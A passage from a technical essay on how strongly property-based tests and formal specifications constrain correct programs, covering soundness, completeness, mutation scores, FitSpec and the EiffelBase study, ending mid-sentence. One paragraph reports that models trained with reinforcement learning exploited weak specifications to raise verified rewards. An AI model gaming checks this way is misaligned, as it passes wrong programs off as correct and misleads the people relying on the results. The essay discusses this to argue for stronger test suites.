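# Measuring how much of correctness a set of properties pins down

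## What a set of properties leaves open

Property-based testing checks software against general statements about its behaviour. An ordinary unit test runs a function on one input and compares the result with an answer the programmer worked out in advance. For example, it might check that reversing [1, 2, 3] gives [3, 2, 1]. A property-based test states something that should hold for every input, then checks it on many inputs that the computer generates. Claessen and Hughes (2000) introduced the method in *QuickCheck*, with a tool of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. Hughes (2020) notes in *How to Specify It!* that by 2019 Wikipedia listed more than 50 reimplementations in 36 languages.

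In Python the usual tool is the Hypothesis library. A test of a sorting function looks like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
def test_my_sort(xs):
    ys = my_sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
```

The last line contains the property, a condition on a program's input and output that every correct program must satisfy. Here, no element may be larger than the one after it. The line beginning with `@given` contains the generator, the code that produces the inputs. A property-based test uses the generator to produce many inputs and checks the property on each. A property suite is several properties for one task, together with the code that checks them. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, Sunshine and Lemieux, 2023) defines the aim formally. Given a function f,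 a set X of possible inputs and a property P, the tester wants to know whether P(x, f(x)) holds for every x in X. Since X is usually far too large to test in full, the test checks only a sample.

Vikram and colleagues discuss almost the same test for Python's built-in `sorted` and point out two gaps in it. The generator never produces the empty list, and the property does not check whether the output contains the same elements as the input. The second gap is worse. A function that always returns an empty list will pass every run, because an empty list has no two elements out of order.

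### Sound and complete

Programmers accept such gaps because the alternative requires a correct answer for every input, which they often don't have. Hughes uses list reversal as an example. A property that compares `reverse xs` with the expected result has to compute that result, which means implementing `reverse` again. The second implementation takes as much work to write as the first and may well repeat its misconceptions. Hughes instead tests a weaker property, that reversing a list twice gives back the original list, which can be checked without knowing the expected result. A function that returns its input unchanged also satisfies this property, although a unit test on [1, 2, 3] would catch it.

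Sometimes a trusted program does exist and can serve as a reference solution, a program taken as correct and used to check others. Researchers who study properties usually want one, because they must know which programs are wrong before they can count how many of those satisfy the properties. But a trusted reference can itself be wrong. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) screened 762 reference contracts (formal statements of what a function requires of its input and guarantees about its output), selected 61 for review, and labelled 36 of those as candidate defects.

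A property is sound if no correct program violates it. Vikram and colleagues give an example of an unsound property from a language model's test of `numpy.cumsum`, a function that computes running totals. The test requires the output to always have the same shape as the input, but the documentation guarantees this only in certain cases, and the correct function violates it on the input 0. A suite of properties is complete if no wrong program satisfies it. A suite's strength is how much wrong behaviour it excludes, with completeness as the upper limit.

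*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses soundness and completeness as set inclusions. Let B be the set of input-output pairs that the program can produce and S the set of pairs that the specification accepts. The specification is sound if B lies inside S and complete if S lies inside B. *SpecRL* takes an existing program as given, so its B is whatever that program does. To judge properties of a task, we instead let B contain every pair that some correct program could produce.

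Some papers swap the meanings of "soundness" and "completeness". *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) defines them as above, but *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) classifies a specification that accepts wrong answers as a soundness failure, and *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests a specification for completeness by checking whether it accepts correct outputs. Both usages make sense. The definitions above treat a specification as a bug alarm, which is sound if every alarm points to a real bug. The swapped definitions treat it as a filter, which is sound if every answer it accepts is right.

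A sound property, meaning one that no correct program violates, is easy to write but may not reject any wrong programs. The property "always true" is sound but rejects nothing, because no program can violate it. *Spec-Harness* (2026) scores postconditions (conditions on a function's output, given its input), and it gives the postcondition "true" 1.0 for correctness and 0.0 for completeness.

People often write milder versions of that property in earnest. Hughes writes four properties for a library of binary search trees, each requiring an operation to return a properly ordered tree, and observes that all four would pass if every operation returned the empty tree. They would also pass if `insert` deleted the key it should add. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) considers a sorting program with the postcondition that its output has the same length as its input,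 which a program that sorts in descending order also satisfies. Huang and colleagues describe a function that should return the largest element of an array, with a specification that requires the result to be at least as large as every element. For the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], that specification accepts 100. In *Verus-SpecGym*, a language model had to specify that the two numbers in a pair have no common factor, but it checked only that they are not both even, so its specification accepts the pair (3, 6).

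A few short properties can determine a function completely, though. Claessen and Hughes note that two laws do this for list reversal: reversing a one-element list leaves it unchanged, and reversing two lists joined together gives the reversed second list followed by the reversed first. Any longer list splits into one-element lists, so the first law determines how each piece is reversed and the second determines the order in which the pieces are rejoined. Four properties of a search tree, by contrast, allow a library that does nothing. It is hard to tell the two situations apart by eye, so a case small enough to count in full helps.

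### Sorting lists of three symbols

There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 lists of length 3 whose elements are 0, 1 or 2. Suppose the task is to sort such a list, and every candidate program returns a list of the same kind. Each of the 27 inputs then has 27 possible outputs, so there are 27<sup>27</sup> different functions, about 4.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and exactly one of them sorts. (Two programs that give the same output for every input count as one function.) Singling out one of these functions takes about 128 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

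The first property is that the output is in order. Ten of the 27 lists are in order: 000, 001, 002, 011, 012, 022, 111, 112, 122 and 222. That leaves 10 possible outputs for each input and 10<sup>27</sup> functions, or about 90 bits. The most obvious property of sorting therefore removes less than a third of the freedom, measured in bits. It doesn't mention the input, so a program that always returns 000 satisfies it.

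A second property requires the input and output to contain the same symbols, which in Python is `set(xs) == set(ys)`. Three of the inputs consist of one symbol repeated, and six contain all three symbols. On those nine, the two properties together allow only the correct output. The other 18 inputs contain exactly two different symbols, and the two properties allow two outputs for each. For the input 010, both 001 and 011 are in order and contain a 0 and a 1. Two choices on each of the 18 inputs give 2<sup>18</sup> = 262,144 functions, or 18 bits.

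The gap closes if we add a third property, that each symbol must occur as many times in the output as in the input. The only output then allowed for 010 is 001, and the other 17 inputs are also left with one output each. Only one function remains, so the freedom is zero bits and the suite is complete. The third property also makes the second redundant, since equal counts imply the same set of symbols. The same gap appears outside this toy example. In *FitSpec*, Braquehais and Runciman (2016) searched for wrong functions that satisfy five plausible properties of sorting, and the smallest one they found turned 001 into 011.

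The count so far covers all functions, most of which don't come close to sorting. A tester may care more about programs that are nearly right. There are 702 functions that differ from sorting on exactly one input, since there are 27 inputs and 26 possible wrong outputs for each. Testers call these mutants, meaning deliberately altered versions of a correct program. A suite kills a mutant by rejecting it; otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of faulty mutants that the suite kills.

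A mutant survives the property "the output is in order" if its one wrong output is an ordered list. Each input has nine such wrong outputs, so 243 mutants survive and the property kills 459, a score of 65.4%. With the second property added, a mutant survives only if its wrong output is for one of the 18 inputs with two different symbols and is the one other output the properties permit. Eighteen mutants survive and 684 are killed, a score of 97.4%. The full suite kills all 702.

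The first two properties score 97.4%, yet they accept a program that is wrong on 18 of the 27 inputs. The program sorts correctly except when the list contains exactly two different symbols, in which case it swaps their counts, turning 001 into 011 and 011 into 001. It satisfies both properties on every input, so more testing against them will never expose it. This is possible because each of the 18 surviving mutants makes its mistake on a different input, and one program can make all 18 mistakes.

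A more natural program removes the repeats, sorts what is left, and pads the result to length 3 by repeating the largest symbol. It too passes the first two properties, and it is wrong on the nine inputs where the smaller of two symbols occurs twice. An even more natural mistake is possible if the output may have any length. The introductory example in *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a quicksort that drops duplicates of its pivot, the element around which it divides the list. It returns each symbol once, in order. Its output satisfies "in order" and "same symbols" on every list, yet it is wrong for the 21 of the 27 lists that contain a repeat. Catching the error requires a comparison of counts, which Jing and colleagues include.

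### Three measures that come apart

The example gives three measures of a suite's strength. The first is the freedom left, the number of functions that satisfy the suite. The second is the share of wrong programs the suite rejects, of which the mutation score is one case. The third is the error of the programs that pass, meaning how often such a program gives a wrong output. None of the three gets worse as properties are added, but they are different quantities, as two more suites show. Both use the complete set of properties, but the generator of one never produces a certain list, and the generator of the other never produces four lists.

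| Suite | Functions left | Single-input faults rejected (of 702) | Most inputs a passing program can get wrong (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 27<sup>27</sup> (128 bits) | 0 | 27 |
| In order | 10<sup>27</sup> (90 bits) | 459 (65.4%) | 27 |
| In order, same symbols | 2<sup>18</sup> (18 bits) | 684 (97.4%) | 18 |
| In order, same counts | 1 (0 bits) | 702 (100%) | 0 |
| In order, same counts, one list never tried | 27 (4.8 bits) | 676 (96.3%) | 1 |
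| In order, same counts, four lists never tried | 27<sup>4</sup> (19 bits) | 598 (85.2%) | 4 |

The "same symbols" suite has a higher mutation score than the suite that never tries a certain list, 97.4% against 96.3%, but it admits a program that is wrong on 18 inputs, while the other admits errors on only one. The suite that misses four lists leaves slightly more freedom than "same symbols" does, 19 bits against 18, and rejects far fewer mutants, yet its worst passing program is wrong on only four inputs. The measures disagree because freedom and mutation score both depend on how many outputs remain possible at each input, although they weigh that number differently. The worst-case error counts only the inputs where more than one output remains possible.

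Two of the three measures also need a further choice before they yield a number. For the share rejected, that choice is the pool of wrong programs. For the same task, "in order" rejects 65.4% of the pool if it consists of the 702 near misses. If the pool is all wrong functions, it rejects all but about two in a trillion, because a function with outputs filled in at random almost never produces 27 ordered lists.

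A small pool of mutants can miss the ones that a suite fails to kill. If 20 of the 702 mutants are drawn at random, the "same symbols" suite has about a 59% chance of killing them all. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) counts a set of postconditions as complete if it passes the available tests and rejects every automatically generated mutant. A set can meet that standard and still fall well short of completeness in the strict sense.

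The error of passing programs depends on which passing program and which inputs are considered. The worst function that satisfies "same symbols" is wrong on 18 of the 27 lists, while one picked at random from the 262,144 that satisfy it is wrong on nine on average. Both figures treat the lists as equally likely. If lists rarely contained repeats, the same programs would rarely fail.

The freedom left is an attractive measure because it needs no such choice, but nobody can count it outside toy cases. A function on lists of arbitrary length, for example, has infinitely many possible inputs. Sometimes one can prove that a specification is equivalent to a trusted one, which shows that it leaves no additional freedom.

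VerusEval applies both kinds of check to the same material, which gives some idea of how much their results differ in practice. Wang and colleagues had language models write contracts for programs in the language Rust, along with proofs for Verus, a tool that checks whether a program satisfies its contract. They then tested the contracts on wrong outputs. In the toy example, this would be the same as trying the 702 mutants, since each stands for one wrong input-output pair. On average, the contracts in files that Verus had accepted rejected 95.8% of the wrong outputs. But Verus could prove only 69.4% of the contracts to be at least as strong as the reference contract, and only 46.8% to be equivalent to it.

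The difference may not all be hidden weakness, because a failed proof does not show that two contracts differ, and a contract can miss equivalence by being stricter than the reference. Another experiment in the same study avoids both problems. The researchers took contracts that were equivalent to their references, weakened the guarantee about the output in 415 cases, and used Verus to confirm each time that the new version was weaker. The stock of wrong outputs exposed 334 of the 415. The remaining fifth went undetected, mostly because the stock contained no wrong output that the weakened contract accepted and the original rejected.

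Each measure has its defenders. Prasetya and colleagues want full postconditions, which accept every correct output and reject every wrong one, and by that standard any freedom to return a wrong output is a defect. *POSTCONDBENCH* and *Spec-Harness* belong to a large body of work that scores specifications by the faults they reject, which one can compute for almost any program. The error of passing programs matters to people who use a suite as a filter, because those are the programs they will end up using.

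How much the disagreement matters depends on where the programs come from. A human programmer who tries to write a sorting function will seldom produce the one that swaps the counts, so a suite that fails to rule it out may do no harm for years. The gap matters more when the suite supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many programs and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training then favors any program that passes, whether or not it is correct. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) found that models exploited weak specifications in a run that raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%. A "same symbols" reward would give the program that is wrong on two thirds of its inputs the same score as the one that sorts.

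## The view that a strong suite admits only correct functions

One way to keep such a program from passing is to require a complete suite, which rejects every wrong program, including those nobody has thought of. Strength is then defined logically, without a list of faults.

Completeness, unlike a score against faults, doesn't depend on which faults are in the pool. A proof of completeness rules out every fault, alone or in combination. A tester who asks whether "in order" and "same symbols" determine the output for 010 will find that they don't, even without having imagined a program that swaps the counts.

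Scores can also depend on quirks of the tools that compute them. *Spec-Harness* gives an example that applies the mutant-based completeness rate from FormalBench, an earlier benchmark, to a function that swaps the case of a letter. An exact postcondition for every branch scores 0.94, while the postcondition "true" scores 0.09. The 0.09 comes from one mutant that fails under any postcondition, because its altered code contains a range check that the verifier cannot prove.

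### Looking for cases without an answer

Guttag and Horning described an early form of the logical view in 1978, which they called "sufficient completeness". Hughes summarises the idea by dividing a data type's operations into those that return a value of the type and observations, which return something else. A specification is sufficiently complete if it determines the value of every observation. Meyer (2019), in *Are my requirements complete?*, still recommends sufficient completeness to practitioners as a partial answer to the question in his title.

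A stack, in which the last item added is the first to come off, shows how to check this. Guttag, Horowitz and Musser (1976), in *The Design of Data Type Specifications*, give it six axioms:

```
POP(NEWSTACK) = NEWSTACK          POP(PUSH(s, i)) = s
TOP(NEWSTACK) = UNDEFINED         TOP(PUSH(s, i)) = i
ISNEWSTACK(NEWSTACK) = true       ISNEWSTACK(PUSH(s, i)) = false
```

`NEWSTACK` is the empty stack, `PUSH` adds an item, `POP` removes the top item and `TOP` reads it. The two axioms for `POP` let us write any stack using only `NEWSTACK` and `PUSH`. A stack therefore has two possible forms, and each of the three other operations needs a defined result for both. That makes six cases, with one axiom for each.

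Suppose a program pushes 3, pushes 7, pops once and reads the top. The axiom for `POP(PUSH(s, i))` reduces the stack to `PUSH(NEWSTACK, 3)`, and the axiom for `TOP(PUSH(s, i))` then gives 3. Without the axiom for `POP(PUSH(s, i))`, the calculation cannot continue, and a version of `POP` that empties the whole stack satisfies the other five axioms. The tester can find the missing case from the axioms alone.

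A list of hardware assertions has no such grid of cases to fill in. The designer can keep adding assertions, and the University of Cambridge's *Is a formal specification complete?* points out that it is unclear when to stop. Claessen's *A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (2007) presents an analysis that looks for "forgotten cases", situations in which the properties do not constrain a certain output at a certain moment. The engineer inspects each one and decides whether a property is missing. Unlike similar earlier analyses, Claessen's uses only the properties and does not need a design.

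*Complete Specification Mining*, by Martino, Riener and Fey, calls a set of properties complete with respect to a design if every system that satisfies the set is equivalent to that design, meaning that the two give the same outputs in every reachable state and for every input. The researchers tried this on a small counter with three one-bit memory cells, one output and no inputs. A program enumerated candidate properties and kept those that the counter satisfies, which gave 22 properties in under ten seconds. They then built a second circuit by filling in truth tables from the 22 properties alone, and a checker confirmed that it was equivalent to the first. Checking one circuit does not by itself cover every circuit that satisfies the properties, but a truth table with no blanks defines only one function.

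### Arguing that nothing is missing

Nobody can list the cases of a function on trees of any size, but an induction can cover them all. Hughes gives two properties of `union`, which merges two search trees of keys and values, and credits the idea to Claessen:

```
union nil t               =  t
union (insert k v t) t'   ≈  insert k v (union t t')
```

`nil` is the empty tree, and ≈ means that two trees hold the same keys and values, perhaps in different shapes. The first property gives the answer when the first tree is empty. A non-empty first tree is a smaller tree with one more entry, so the second property turns its union with the second tree into the union of the smaller tree with the second tree, followed by an insertion. Repeating this step eventually makes the first tree empty.

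If the first tree maps 1 to a and 2 to b, and the second maps 2 to c, applying the second property twice moves both insertions outside the union. This leaves the union of `nil` with the second tree, which equals the second tree by the first property. Inserting b under key 2 replaces c, and inserting a under key 1 gives a tree that maps 1 to a and 2 to b. The two properties therefore determine which value the union keeps when both trees contain a key, although neither is explicitly about duplicate keys.

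The induction relies on `insert` being correct and treating trees with the same contents alike. Hughes points out a less obvious assumption, that inserting one entry into a smaller tree can produce every non-empty tree. If `delete` or `union` could return a tree of some other shape, the two properties would not determine how to merge it. To test the assumption, he writes a function that lists the insertions needed to rebuild a given tree, and checks that they reproduce the tree exactly, including its shape. His generator builds trees by insertion, so this check could never fail on generated trees. He therefore also runs it on the trees that `delete` and `union` return. Because the premises have passed tests but have not been proved, the result is weaker than a full proof, though much better than a proof with unexamined premises.

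Hughes has a shorter route to completeness, which he calls model-based properties. Such a property compares an operation with a simpler version of it on simpler data, in this case an ordered list of keys and values. For `insert`, it requires that

```
toList (insert k v t)  =  L.insert (k, v) (deleteKey k (toList t))
```

where `toList` lists the contents of a tree in order and `L.insert` is ordinary insertion into an ordered list. For every input, the right-hand side is one definite list, so the new tree can have only one possible content. Five such properties, one for each operation of the library, fix what any sequence of operations will show to its user. In Hughes's trial on eight faulty versions, each of them caught every bug in its own operation.

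Completeness doesn't always require a model. The website of Hypothesis gives the example of binary search, where the task is to find the smallest index at which a value can go into a sorted list without breaking the order. Three properties suffice:

- The result is a valid index.
- Inserting the value there leaves the list sorted.
- Inserting it at any smaller index does not.

Suppose two different indices satisfied all three properties. By the second property, inserting at the smaller index would leave the list sorted, but by the third property applied to the larger index, the same insertion would leave it unsorted. So at most one index can satisfy all three. For example, inserting 3 into [1, 3, 3, 5] at index 1, 2 or 3 keeps the list sorted, so the answer is 1.

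All these arguments depend on the properties holding on every input, but a test checks only some inputs. The same Hypothesis page shows a faulty binary search that returns as soon as it finds the value, even if the value also appears earlier. This violates the third property, but the test usually took two to five runs to catch it.

### Measuring against a reference

Most suites are incomplete, and a yes-or-no verdict does not tell how close they come. A graded version of the view compares a suite with a reference specification and asks a prover whether the first implies the second. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, do this for contracts that a model writes in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Write P for a contract's condition on the input and Q for its guarantee about the output. The generated contract counts as at least as strong as the reference if the verifier can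 prove both of these:

```
P_ref  ⇒  P_gen
P_ref  ⇒  (Q_gen ⇒ Q_ref)
```

The first line requires the generated contract to allow every input that the reference allows. The second requires that, on those inputs, every output that satisfies the generated contract also satisfies the reference. The contract that accepts 100 as the largest element of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] fails this check if the reference also requires the result to be in the array. Yan and colleagues call the share of contracts that pass the spec superiority rate. The 69.4% that Wang and colleagues report for Rust contracts comes from the same kind of check.

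In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) allow partial credit. They assembled 50 C programs with reference specifications, most of which three doctoral students had written and cross-checked. Recall is the share of reference clauses that the generated clauses cover, according to a verifier, and precision is the share of generated clauses that are correct. Their system, running on GPT-5, reached 75.9% recall and 96.7% precision. Preguss, an earlier system running on the same model, had 93.7% precision but only 30.7% recall. Ma and colleagues attribute the low recall to Preguss's focus on run-time errors, which has little to do with what a function should return.

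Weaknesses in the reference or the prover affect both measures. A contract can imply a reference that is itself incomplete, as Huang and colleagues show with a search method whose reference never specifies when the answer must be "found". *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) reports that it was hard to automate proofs that a trusted program meets its specification, even when the specification was right, so either the specification or the prover could have caused a failure. The rates are therefore best taken as lower bounds on how many contracts match the reference.

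### What strong contracts found in EiffelBase

Writing complete guarantees takes work, so defenders of the practice need evidence that it finds bugs. The best evidence comes from *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues, 2012), which studied EiffelBase, a library of data structures for the language Eiffel. Programmers had used the library for more than 20 years, and it already had contracts. The researchers kept the code of 21 classes but replaced the guarantees with strong ones that describe each operation's effect on a mathematical model, such as a sequence. They counted a guarantee as complete if, for each state of the model before a call, it allowed only one state afterwards.

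One operation, `merge_right`, inserts a second list into the first after a cursor. The original contract required the new length to be the sum of the two old lengths and the cursor to stay in the same position. When the cursor stood before the first element, the second list went in one place too late. Merging the letters of "un" into those of "fold" gave "funold", although the right answer was "unfold". Both have six letters, so the wrong result satisfied the old contract. The strong contract specifies the whole resulting sequence, and automatic testing against it found the error.

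The researchers ran the same random testing tool on both versions for a total of 1,680 hours. Testing found 48 real faults with the original contracts and 103 with the strong ones. The original contracts could not have detected 62 of those 103. The library's developers confirmed 107 of the 110 distinct faults as bugs to fix. Eleven faults were found through conditions that a tool had generated from short annotations, such as a statement that an operation may change only one part of an object. Programmers seldom write such conditions by hand because it is tedious, and a criterion of completeness helps them notice that something is missing.

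The strong contracts took about a person-month to write, plus a week of preliminary testing, or roughly four faults found per person-day. The ratio of specification to code rose from 0.20 to 0.46. Checking the longer contracts did not noticeably slow the tests.

This is good evidence that ordinary contracts were loose enough to miss real bugs in mature code. It is weaker evidence for the value of completeness itself, because the study compared ordinary contracts only with nearly complete ones, and much of the gain might have come from the first few additions. Lists and trees also have obvious mathematical models, and Polikarpova and colleagues accept that other kinds of program may be harder to specify this way.

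### Tasks with many right answers

Suppose the task is to return the position of a largest element in a list. For the list [1, 1, 0], both the first and the second position are right. If a suite counts as complete only when a single function satisfies it, no sound suite for this task can be complete.

The reply is to treat correctness as a relation between inputs and outputs, as the set B in the definitions of soundness and completeness already does. B can hold several right outputs for one input, so a suite that accepts exactly the pairs in B may admit many functions, all of them correct. (A property that compares several calls, such as reversing a list twice, does not reduce to a set of pairs. For such suites one compares sets of functions: every function that satisfies the suite must be a correct one.)

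Among the 27 lists of three symbols, the largest symbol occurs once in 15 lists, twice in nine, and three times in three. That gives 2<sup>9</sup> × 3<sup>3</sup> = 13,824 correct functions, or about 14 bits of freedom that a suite should allow. A suite that requires only that the result be one of the three positions admits 3<sup>27</sup> functions, or about 43 bits. The defect is the difference, 29 bits. A suite that requires the first of the largest elements leaves no freedom and wrongly rejects 13,823 correct functions.

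Logic doesn't determine what belongs in B, so someone still has to decide. Earlier work on the logical view left room for that decision. Guttag and colleagues' axioms for a queue specify what a user can observe but leave open whether the program stores the queue in an array or a linked list. Claessen lets the engineer mark the cases that should stay unconstrained, so that his analysis can distinguish them from cases the engineer overlooked. Polikarpova and colleagues weakened a new contract when it forbade behaviour that the old contracts, the comments and common knowledge did not clearly forbid. Martino and colleagues' criterion, equivalence to an existing design, leaves no such room. It suits engineers who want to recover or reuse that design, but it turns each of the design's arbitrary choices into a requirement.

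### Specifications that are themselves programs

A complete suite can come close to being a second implementation, with the effort and repeated misconceptions that properties were supposed to avoid. Hughes concedes that in complicated cases a model "may resemble the actual implementation more than is healthy". The stack axioms are already a program, and Guttag and colleagues advise readers to understand them as recursive functions. Language models also seem prone to writing specifications that resemble implementations. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) compares generated contracts for 110 programs with an expert's, and includes a postcondition by Claude Opus 4.5 that follows the implementation more closely than the expert's does.

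The binary search properties show that a specification can at least sometimes avoid amounting to a program, since they define the right index without indicating how to search for it. When a specification does amount to a program, that program can be slow and simple. Critics complained that the queue axioms find the front of the queue by starting at the back. Guttag and colleagues answered that a specification explains what an operation should do, not how the eventual program will work.

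Simplicity makes errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. Hughes shows an obvious first draft of the model-based property for `insert` that leaves out the deletion, so the list keeps the old entry when a key is already present. This property was unsound and failed on correct code within a few tests. If the tree code had also kept duplicates, the tree and the list would have agreed and the test would have passed.

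A different objection is that no method can always tell whether a specification is complete. Nipkow and Weikum, in *A Decidability Result about Sufficient-Completeness of Axiomatically Specified Abstract Data Types*, recall that the general problem is unsolvable, but prove that it is decidable for a restricted class of axioms. Roughly, no variable may occur twice on a left-hand side, every expression must reduce to a final form, and the order of the reduction steps must not affect the result. The stack axioms meet all three conditions. Properties in an ordinary Python test can use the whole language, so decidability is not guaranteed for them. However, the general result rules out only a single procedure for all specifications, so one can still prove a particular suite complete, as the inductive argument for `union` does.

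Ranking incomplete suites is the harder problem for this view. Implication orders some pairs. For example, "in order, same symbols" implies "in order", so it is at least as strong. But "in order" and "same counts", taken as separate suites for sorting, do not imply each other, so implication alone cannot rank them. On the 27 lists, "in order" leaves 90 bits of freedom and "same counts" leaves 44, so "same counts" is much stronger by that measure, but we can count the bits only because the example is tiny.

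Recall against a reference depends on how the reference is written. If the reference for sorting consists of the clauses "in order" and "same counts", each suite covers half of it. If the reference instead has a separate clause for the count of each of three symbols, "in order" covers a quarter and "same counts" covers three quarters, although the meaning of the reference hasn't changed.

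## The view that strength is the share of faulty programs rejected

Counting rejected faults ranks the two suites that implication leaves unranked. Of the 702 single-input faults in the sorting example, "in order" rejects 65.4%. "Same counts" accepts a wrong output only if it contains the input's symbols in the wrong order. There are two such outputs for each of the 18 lists with two different symbols and five for each of the six lists with three, so "same counts" accepts 66 faults and rejects 636, or 90.6%. It is stronger by this measure, as it was when we counted bits, and the count requires no proof or reference specification.

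The count also reflects improvements that code coverage misses. Coverage, a common measure of test quality, is the share of a program's code that the tests execute. *Teralizer* (2025), which presents a tool that turns unit tests into property-based tests, explains why coverage cannot measure the improvement. The new test follows the same path through the code as the old one, so coverage stays the same whether the test tries one input or hundreds. Coverage also does not depend on what a test checks. A test that calls a sorting function and asserts nothing covers as much code as one that checks a complete suite.

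### From mutants to a score

The procedure, called mutation analysis, runs as follows:

1. Take a trusted program and confirm that the suite accepts it. Without this step, a suite that rejects everything would get a perfect score.
2. Make many copies of the program with one small change in each, such as `x != y` in place of `x == y`.
3. Run the suite on every copy. It kills a copy if any property fails on any input.
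4. Set aside the copies that behave exactly like the original, which testers call equivalent mutants.
5. Compute the score.
6. Read the survivors, strengthen the suite and repeat.

```
mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)
```

The last step is the main practical attraction, because each surviving mutant is a specific wrong program that the suite accepts. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) automates this step for ordinary tests. Its tool records each mutant's result in a comment beside the line the mutant alters. If no test reaches that line, the tool prompts a language model to test more of the function. If tests reach the line but the mutant survives, the tool prompts the model to strengthen the assertions.

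Equivalent mutants are the main difficulty. Suppose a tool makes 100 mutants and 20 are equivalent. A complete suite kills the other 80 but scores only 80% if the 20 stay in the denominator. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies put the share of equivalent mutants at between 4% and 39%, and that no algorithm can identify them in every case. Shu and colleagues tested detectors on 3,302 pairs of original and mutant in Java and 1,088 in C. Language models fine-tuned for the task were more accurate than compiler-based methods and older learning methods. They still make mistakes, and a detector that labels a faulty mutant equivalent hides a gap in the suite.

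*POSTCONDBENCH* uses a filter that takes less work. It keeps a mutant only if the mutant fails the original code's existing tests. This excludes all mutants equivalent to the original code, along with any faulty ones the tests miss. The remaining faults are probably easier to catch than average, which would raise the scores.

When a task has several right answers, a mutant can also produce different output from the original without being faulty. Such a mutant belongs with the equivalent mutants in step 4, but a tool that compares its output with the original's will count it as faulty.

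### The smallest wrong function first

Braquehais and Runciman designed FitSpec to avoid creating equivalent mutants in the first place. The tool never looks at the source code. Each of its mutants is the original function with a short list of exceptions, for example:

```haskell
sort' [0,0,1] = [0,1,1]
sort' xs      = sort xs
```

The output in an exception always differs from the correct one, so every mutant is a different function from the original. FitSpec tries the mutants in order of size. The size of a whole number is the number itself. The size of a list is its length plus the sizes of its elements, so [0,0,1] has size 4 and [0,1,1] has size 5. The size of a mutant is the number of exceptions plus the sizes of all their inputs and outputs, so the mutant above has size 10. The first survivor is therefore the simplest, and a person can usually see quickly what is wrong with it.

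The main example in the paper starts from five properties of sorting:

1. The output is in order.
2. The output is as long as the input.
3. A value occurs in the output exactly when it occurs in the input.
4. A value is absent from the output exactly when it is absent from the input.
5. If the list is not empty, the output begins with its smallest element.

Braquehais and Runciman ran FitSpec with 4,000 mutants and 4,000 test cases for each property. Three mutants survived. Each returns [0,1,1] for a different one of the inputs [0,0,1], [0,1,0] and [1,0,0], and is correct everywhere else.

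The score is therefore 3,997 out of 4,000, or 99.9%, but it depends on where the run stopped. A mutant that turns [0,1,1] into [0,0,1] also has size 10 and satisfies all five properties. It isn't among the three survivors, so the run must have ended before reaching it. The smallest survivor is more informative than the percentage because it shows that no property checks how often a value occurs.

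Adding the "same counts" property fixes this. With it added and the fourth and fifth properties removed, no mutant survived. FitSpec also produced the correct conjecture that the new property implies the second and third. Dropping those two leaves "in order" and "same counts", the suite that was complete on the 27 lists.

FitSpec gets these conjectures from the same test results. It records which mutants survive each property, then computes which survive each of the 32 subsets of five properties. If two subsets kill the same mutants, it reports a conjecture that they are equivalent. If every mutant that survives one subset also survives another, it reports a conjecture that the first implies the second. In the sorting run, the third and fourth properties killed the same mutants, and every mutant that survived both the first and third also survived the fifth.

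Such a conjecture can be false, because a mutant outside the run might contradict it. Braquehais and Runciman noticed that conjectures often failed when all or none of the mutants survived, so FitSpec labels a conjecture "weak" when the survival rate is close to either extreme. Both conjectures from the first sorting run had that label but were true. Another true conjecture, which surprised a colleague and at least one reviewer, implied that any operation on two truth values must be associative if it returns p when both arguments are p.

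For a library of set operations, a tester used survivors to find gaps in the properties over several rounds. The smallest survivor of the first eight properties was a subset test that counted {0} as a subset of the empty set. No property had required the subset test to return false. After the tester fixed this gap, the next survivor deleted 0 from the empty set and returned {1}. The property for deletion required the deleted element to be gone, but didn't require the rest of the set to stay the same. Strengthening that property, and the similar one for insertion, gave five properties that specify the operations exactly.

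Having no survivors does not prove completeness, however. Consider this property of sorting:

```haskell
insert x (sort xs) == sort (x:xs)
```

One property of sorting is that inserting x into a sorted list gives the same result as adding x first and then sorting. FitSpec reported this property alone as apparently complete. But a function that sorts the list and then appends the largest possible value also satisfies it, despite being wrong on every input. The property relates each result to the result for a list one element shorter, so a mutant that sorts incorrectly on only a few inputs violates it, while a function that is wrong everywhere can still satisfy it.

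The logical view from the previous section reveals this gap immediately. The property is the inductive step of a definition that lacks a base case, because nothing specifies the result for the empty list. FitSpec lets users add their own mutants, but this helps only users who have already thought of the fault.

### Three places to put a fault

Traditional mutation tools alter the source code, so one small edit can change the result for infinitely many inputs. Braquehais and Runciman ran one such tool, MuCheck, on a short quicksort. It generated 13 mutants, and the only one to survive a suite of six properties was equivalent to the original, though MuCheck did not detect this. With only "in order" and "same elements" as properties, three mutants survived, including one with `>` in place of `>=`, which drops repeated elements. FitSpec cannot generate that mutant because it is wrong on every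 list with a repeated element, and FitSpec's mutants can have only finitely many exceptions.

Source mutation works only if the code contains something the tool can alter. For the set library, MuCheck produced no mutants for five of the six operations, perhaps because it had no mutation rules for sets. FitSpec treats the function as a whole, so it needs only a way to enumerate inputs and outputs.

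A third approach runs the original program and then damages its output. Vikram and colleagues use it to ask whether a test checks a particular property from a function's documentation. They define a property mutant as

```
f'(x) = mut(f(x))
```

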